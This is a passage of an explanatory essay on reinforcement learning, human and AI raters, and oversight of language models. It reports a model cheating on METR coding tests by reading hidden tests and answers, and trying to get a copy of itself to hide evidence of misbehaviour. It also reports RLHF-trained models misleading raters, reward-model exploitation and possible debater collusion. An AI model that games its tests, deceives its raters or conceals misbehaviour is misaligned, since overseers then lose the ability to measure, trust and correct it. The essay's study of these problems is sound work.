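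If this holds generally, verifiable rewards have mostly made language models more reliable at things they had already learned from human text, which is far from the discovery that Silver and Sutton hope for. The added reliability is still very useful, because a user who asks once wants the first answer to be right, and 128 attempts help only someone who can tell which of them is correct.

Yue and colleagues' result may not hold generally. They tested open models of modest size that other groups had trained, and they suggest that longer training and interaction with an environment might give different results. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. The full title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning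 Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds "Beyond the Base Model", which directly contradicts Yue and colleagues. A curriculum here chooses or orders problems by difficulty as the policy improves.

On long tasks, a new ability is also hard to distinguish from better odds of success. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so "the base model could already do it" can only mean that it would succeed within a practical number of attempts. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, the policy had some chance at every step from the start, but completing the task was practically impossible. After its odds on each step improved, it sometimes succeeded. A test with a few hundred attempts at contest problems can't rule out such gains.

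### Writing and advice

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in a single solution, and its reasoning was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek brought back much of what it had left out of R1-Zero.

People first rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model used these as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. The team fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand such examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on automatically checked problems. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, added 200,000 on subjects such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the original base model on all 800,000. They then ran a second round of reinforcement learning, with automatic checks for reasoning and two learned reward models for everything else.

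One of these reward models learned helpfulness from 66,000 preference pairs. DeepSeek-V3, not people, judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers varied at random, and the team kept the pairs with a clear winner. The other model learned safety from 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. The second round of training lasted 1,700 steps, and the preference rewards applied only in the last 400, because Guo and colleagues found that more steps with them could lead the policy to exploit the reward model. The supplement shows an example in which the helpfulness reward keeps rising while performance on Codeforces problems falls.

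DeepSeek tested the model after every stage, so its results suggest how much training on checkable problems improves performance on other tasks. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, GPT-4 compares two models' answers to open-ended requests.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, checked problems only | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Base model fine-tuned on readable examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
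| The same after training on checked problems | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Base model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| The same after checks and preference rewards (R1) | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The second and third rows are the most informative because they differ only by training on checked problems. That training added 15 points on the maths contest. On the open-ended requests, it raised one score by about 6 points and lowered the other by about 4. The last stage, which included the preference rewards, added 25 and 17 points to those two scores. R1-Zero's low scores are weaker evidence, since GPT-4 graded only the final part of each response, where R1-Zero tended to give a bare answer.

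The gains in the last row are probably somewhat inflated, because DeepSeek-V3 chose the preferred answers using the Arena-Hard judging prompt, so the policy was partly trained on the criteria later used to evaluate it. But the gains are not only an artefact of AI judges. A week after its release, R1 shared first place in a style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare anonymous models.

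In this case, reinforcement learning on checkable problems did little for open-ended answers, while a short period of preference training improved them a great deal. This is one model from early 2025, and much larger runs on more varied tasks may improve such answers more. The tests also measure which reply a reader prefers at the time. To find out whether such training improves advice, someone would have to track what happened to the people who took the advice, and the quality of research judgment becomes clear only when the chosen projects succeed or fail. Guo and colleagues describe scaling up pure reinforcement learning as an open problem for tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing.

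### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

A policy can sometimes pass an automatic check without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that it completes in half of its attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

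GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

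| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Every attempt at several of the longest and most informative tasks involved cheating, so excluding those attempts left no data for these tasks. Based on other benchmarks and the general trend, METR judged that the model's real abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

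This was a test, not a training run, but the same scores could have been used as rewards. If 15 of 16 attempts at a hard task fail honestly and the other reads the hidden answer, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of 3.87, the largest possible in a group of 16, and training strongly reinforces whatever it did. A lone honest success would be reinforced just as strongly. Loopholes therefore do the most damage on the hardest tasks, where honest successes are rarest and developers most want progress. As with AI raters, more attempts also mean more chances to find a loophole.

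A program that marks only the final answer to a maths problem can't detect invalid reasoning, and Yue and colleagues found such cases only by reading the solutions. They examined the six AIME problems that a trained model answered correctly in less than 5 per cent of its attempts. The automatic score counted all six as solved, but for two of them, none of the attempts with the right answer contained valid reasoning. These numbers are tiny, and flawed reasoning was much rarer on easier problems.

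METR also needed information beyond the score to identify cheating. It defines cheating by reference to a task's intended constraints, some of which existed only in the instructions or in the designers' minds. Someone had to decide that reading one file was cheating while reading another was good engineering. A program or a language model can search other attempts for the same trick only after that decision.

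Developers might also be tempted to train the policy not to get caught. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to penalise what a model writes in its private reasoning, because penalties would put pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR says that it might become more worried if future models appeared to cheat much less, because they could have learned to evade the monitoring. It adds that a test before release cannot show whether this has happened, because finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

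## Whether AI judges can be better than the people they learned from

Developers who want to train without hiring raters need an AI judge for work that no program can grade. AI ratings are cheap enough to remove the limit on quantity, but their quality is still limited unless the judge can avoid the mistakes of the people it learned from, whether it learned from their preference labels or their writing.

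### Random errors and shared ones

Suppose a careful answer is really 0.5 points better than a confident but less accurate one. Each rater's estimate of the difference contains a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, which comes from haste, mood or personal taste. All the raters also overrate confidence, by 0.8 points. If a developer averages the estimates of n raters, the expected squared error is

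b² + s²/n,

where b is the bias that the raters share and s is the standard deviation of their random errors. Hiring more raters reduces only the second term. The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of this formula, and the chance that the average favours the careful answer if the random errors follow a normal distribution.

| Raters | Typical error, no shared bias | Typical error, shared bias | Careful answer wins, no shared bias | Careful answer wins, shared bias |
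|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.15 | 60% | 44% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.02 | 79% | 32% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 99% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.80 | Almost 100% | About 0.0001% |

When raters share this bias, one of them is more likely to pick the right answer than a thousand of them together, because a single rater's random error sometimes cancels the bias. Similarly, using extra computation to run an AI judge a thousand times on the same pair of answers averages out the randomness in its sampling but leaves any bias it learned.

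### Flaws that raters overlook

Raters are likely to share errors wherever good judgment takes effort, because a fluent style is easier to notice than a false premise. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds this to the usual model of preference labels. The log odds of choosing answer A over answer B, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, become

η + β × Δ,

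where Δ is how much better A is on full reflection, β is how much of that difference reaches the rater, and η is a pull towards one answer that has nothing to do with Δ, such as a liking for a familiar format. The Bradley-Terry formula is the special case in which β is always 1 and η always 0.

An even split between raters can then mean either that the answers are equally good or that one has a serious flaw that hardly anybody noticed. A reward model treats both cases as a tie. More labels can in principle reveal the flaw if raters notice it occasionally, but the number needed rises steeply as they notice it less often. By Xing's formula, picking the better answer with at most a 5 per cent chance of error takes at least about 3.24 / (βΔ)² labels, so no number is enough if β is zero. If Δ is 1, the minimum is about 324 labels when β is 0.1 and 32,400 when β is 0.01.

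Labels cannot correct the pull η, because the reward model learns it as if it were part of the answer's value. Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking, even when there is no such pull and most raters are right about every pair. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B the second and C the worst. Only 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, and the same share prefer A to C, because A's merits are hard to see. But 88 per cent prefer B to C, because C's faults are obvious. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores put B first, however many labels the developer collects.

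Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena. If every chatbot had one underlying score, circular patterns in the votes, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, should arise only by chance. Among about 15,000 votes on 32 models, circular patterns made up 4.2 per cent of the variation, where chance alone would give 2.5 per cent on average. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, and it weakens when ties count as half a win. Different users asking different questions could also produce the difference, so it is only slight evidence about attention.

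Training can make raters overlook more mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people mark answers from small models before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which. Raters had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. After RLHF they approved more of the models' answers, but the models were hardly more accurate. On the passage questions, the raters' error rate rose from 41 to 48 per cent with one reward model and from 43 to 59 per cent with another. On the programs it rose from 31 to 46 per cent. An error rate of 59 per cent is worse than guessing, so the models' arguments were steering people towards wrong answers.

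The raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not become lazier. But their time limits were severe. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The reward for programming also came from two easy tests that imitated how people check code, not from a model of human ratings. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which points to the reward as the cause.

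These raters were worse at spotting mistakes after training than before, which is a problem for collecting fresh labels as training goes on. An AI judge trained on the later labels would have learned from less reliable raters.

### Students that outperform their supervisors

A judge does not have to be as unreliable as its labels, however, because it can also draw on what it learned in pretraining. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI, using weak models in place of people. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on the small one's labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

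PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the small one's labels and "ceiling" its accuracy when trained on correct ones. In one experiment, an old image-recognition network that classified 56.6 per cent of pictures correctly supervised a much better one. The student reached 64.2 per cent, and the ceiling was 74.9 per cent. The PGR was therefore 7.6 / 18.3, or 42 per cent. A PGR of zero would mean that the student had learned only to be as good as its supervisor.

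| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of the best extra method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, smallest supervisor and largest student | About 25% | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Better results when models of intermediate size passed on the labels |
| Predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10% | 10 to 20 points more |

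The method that worked so well on the language tasks rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. For preferences, training the student first on the text of the answers, without showing it which ones people had preferred, helped.

The last row matters most for AI judges, and its result is by far the weakest. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to models beyond human ability, and they leave open why preferences are so much harder. The "correct" labels in that row were themselves human preferences, so a student that judged better than the raters would have scored lower for it. The result therefore shows how well a large model can recover human preferences from a poor copy of them, not whether it can judge better than people.

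Their experiments on types of error address the question more directly. In one, a student that could reproduce its supervisor's predictions exactly ended up hardly any better than the supervisor. In another, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as the supervisor's, and the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could copy, the student recovered to about the supervisor's own accuracy. It had removed the random errors and kept the supervisor's mistakes, as the formula for averaging raters would predict.

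In the most extreme version, the researchers wrote the supervisor's opinion into every question, so the student could score perfectly in training by repeating it. On the language tasks, the average PGR fell from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and with the confidence method it fell from about 80 per cent to 5 per cent.

Whether an AI judge can become better than its raters depends partly on how easily it can predict their mistakes. Burns and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that larger student models copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did. But those supervisors were small language models, whose particular mistakes rarely appear in the text the students were trained on, whereas people's mistakes are common in such text. The researchers warn that their results may be too optimistic, because future models will be very good at predicting what a person would say.

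Longer training made the student copy more of its supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the correct labels often rose and then fell before it had seen all the supervisor's labels once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have added about 15 points to the performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

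Theoretical work since then has mostly explained these limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the supervisor's quality and the training objective. It recommends using an accurate, well-calibrated supervisor, which for human raters means finding better raters. It also recommends not training the student on the supervisor's labels for too long. Under certain assumptions, it proves that the student outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount the two disagree.

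Another approach is to collect labels only on cases that people can judge reliably and hope that the model generalizes to harder ones. When Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct labels, the models improved on somewhat harder puzzles but not on the hardest ones. On several language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. InstructGPT's training in effect relied on this kind of generalization, because its contractors skipped items they felt unqualified to judge.

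### Critics and debates

Developers can also try to improve the labels by helping raters. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family trained with RLHF to critique code. For most of its training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, recorded what they had changed, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they were less likely to reward a critique that merely sounded expert.

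CriticGPT found far more of the hidden bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, even though those contractors reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece. For ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than people did. Contractors who used its critiques wrote more complete reviews than unaided contractors, with fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone.

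Larger models missed fewer hidden bugs even without the special training. By a rough extrapolation, a model without it would need about 30 times as much pretraining computation to match the version of CriticGPT trained by reinforcement learning alone. The contractors' work therefore substituted for a great deal of computation in 2024. If Sutton's argument is right, cheaper computation should erode that advantage, though a larger model could benefit from the same training too.

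McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic over ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors read the critique and marked the answer down substantially in 24 per cent of cases. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low marks to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours the critic, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and reviewers may too readily accept a plausible complaint. Even so, the critic flagged hundreds of probable errors in data that OpenAI had been using for training.

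The study did not include training a new policy on the improved labels, which would have been expensive. McAleese and colleagues mention that the improvement might not carry over to a new policy, because a critic can remove some human biases but introduce others. If every rater uses the same critic, errors that used to vary from person to person may become shared.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied a form of debate in which two models argue for different answers over three rounds, and a third reads the transcript and picks a winner. The judge cannot see the source text, so it depends on each debater to expose the other's false claims. The researchers tried many pairings of judges and debaters and gave each model separate Elo ratings, as in chess, for judging and debating. They compared these with the model's Chatbot Arena rating, which they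 used as a measure of general ability.

On a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at persuading judges to choose the wrong answer. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, and on a fourth neither skill changed much with capability. If this pattern holds, a better judge helps, and a stronger debater does not cancel the benefit. That would favor AI feedback, because more computation can improve the judge.

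The outlook is worse when the judge is much weaker than the debaters. Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines to estimate how often oversight succeeds when the gap in general ability is 400 points. At that gap, Chatbot Arena's users would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91 per cent of the time. They estimated that debate would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time, even with the best number of intermediate models, each overseeing the next. A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50 per cent of the time, so debate in this form helps a much weaker judge very little.

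The estimate extrapolates from simple fitted lines and depends on the debaters actually opposing each other. Two advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge, or one side might be easier to argue persuasively whether or not it is true. The measure of general ability also comes from public votes, so it includes any biases the voters share.

### AI judges that favour their own answers

AI judges also have biases of their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews studies in which judges favoured answers for their position, length or emotional tone, or followed what they took to be majority opinion. Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Lee and colleagues reduced position bias by showing the judge the answers in both orders.

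A judge's preference for its own answers is harder to remove. It is also hard to measure, because the judge's own answers may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge compared with a much weaker model could correctly choose its own answer every time, and that early studies did not separate such correct choices from bias.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), a study of medical questions, avoids the problem by comparing the rank that a judge gives its own answer with the rank that other models give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other models did, including judges whose answers rarely came first. Removing the rubric did not weaken this bias, and it was about 8 per cent smaller when the judges could see the models' names than when the names were hidden. The judges seem to favour their own style of writing,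 whether or not they are told who wrote an answer. The method would miss a bias that all the models share, because such a bias would affect both rankings.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports judges' bias towards their own output as a ratio, where 1 means no bias. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the ratio was 1.88 for output that the judge recognised as its own. Familiar wording explains only part of the bias. When the researchers compared only the texts that each judge found most predictable, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, but on HealthBench, a test of health advice, it was 1.03, or almost no bias.

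AI judges may also favour other models from their own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that judge text about images. All of them favoured their own output, though GPT-4o did so relatively little. In nine of the 12 pairings of a Qwen judge with a different Qwen model, the judge was biased towards that model. If each pairing were a coin toss, nine or more would show such a bias about 7 per cent of the time, so this result is only suggestive.

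These biases do more obvious damage when developers compare models than when they train one. In training, the judge usually compares several answers from the same policy. An equal bonus for every answer would cancel out, but the bonus is unlikely to be equal. If the judge gives a larger bonus to answers that resemble its own, training will push the policy towards the judge's habits, good and bad. A panel of unrelated judges would dilute the influence of any one judge's habits.

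### Human checks that can expose a shared error

A check can expose an error that all the raters make only if it uses information that the ordinary rating process lacks. Researchers could measure rater error only because they had such information. For the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used, three to five people had settled each correct answer without a time limit. For the programs, there were 34 tests per problem on average, while raters tended to write two or three simple ones. CriticGPT's developers knew about the bugs because they had planted them.

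An expert audit of this kind, like an audit of win rates, does not have to grow with the number of rollouts. Experts have to examine about 385 wrong answers to estimate, within five percentage points, how often a judge approves them. At an assumed two hours and $200 per answer, that would cost $77,000. The experts also have to know what to look for. OpenAI's instructions to the testers of its flattering GPT-4o update did not specify this.

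Developers could better choose which judgments to audit by recording how long raters take. Xing analysed almost 32,000 choices by 25 people who had to say which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time therefore gave some indication of how large that difference was, which the choice alone did not. Judging an essay is a very different task, but if raters split evenly and all answered in seconds, it might be worth having someone with much more time review the essays.

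Attempts to automate this kind of check have had mixed results. One technique, which examines a model's internal activity for signs that it is producing a bad answer, was almost perfect at catching a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code under certain conditions. But when Wen and colleagues tried a similar technique on their own models, which had become misleading through ordinary RLHF, it did little better than guessing.

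Experts can also share errors, like the doctors in the earlier example who underrated the new treatment. Later outcomes, such as their patients' recoveries, can expose these errors when the advice has measurable results, such as whether software keeps running or a forecast comes true. Developers would have to record the judge's scores at the time and compare them with the results months later, using enough cases to separate good advice from luck.

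Outcomes also exist only for advice that somebody followed. If the doctors and an AI judge trained on their opinions both reject the new treatment, no patient receives it, so nobody finds out that it works. To discover the error, someone has to test a few options that the judge scores badly, which is easy with a computer program but much harder to justify with a patient.
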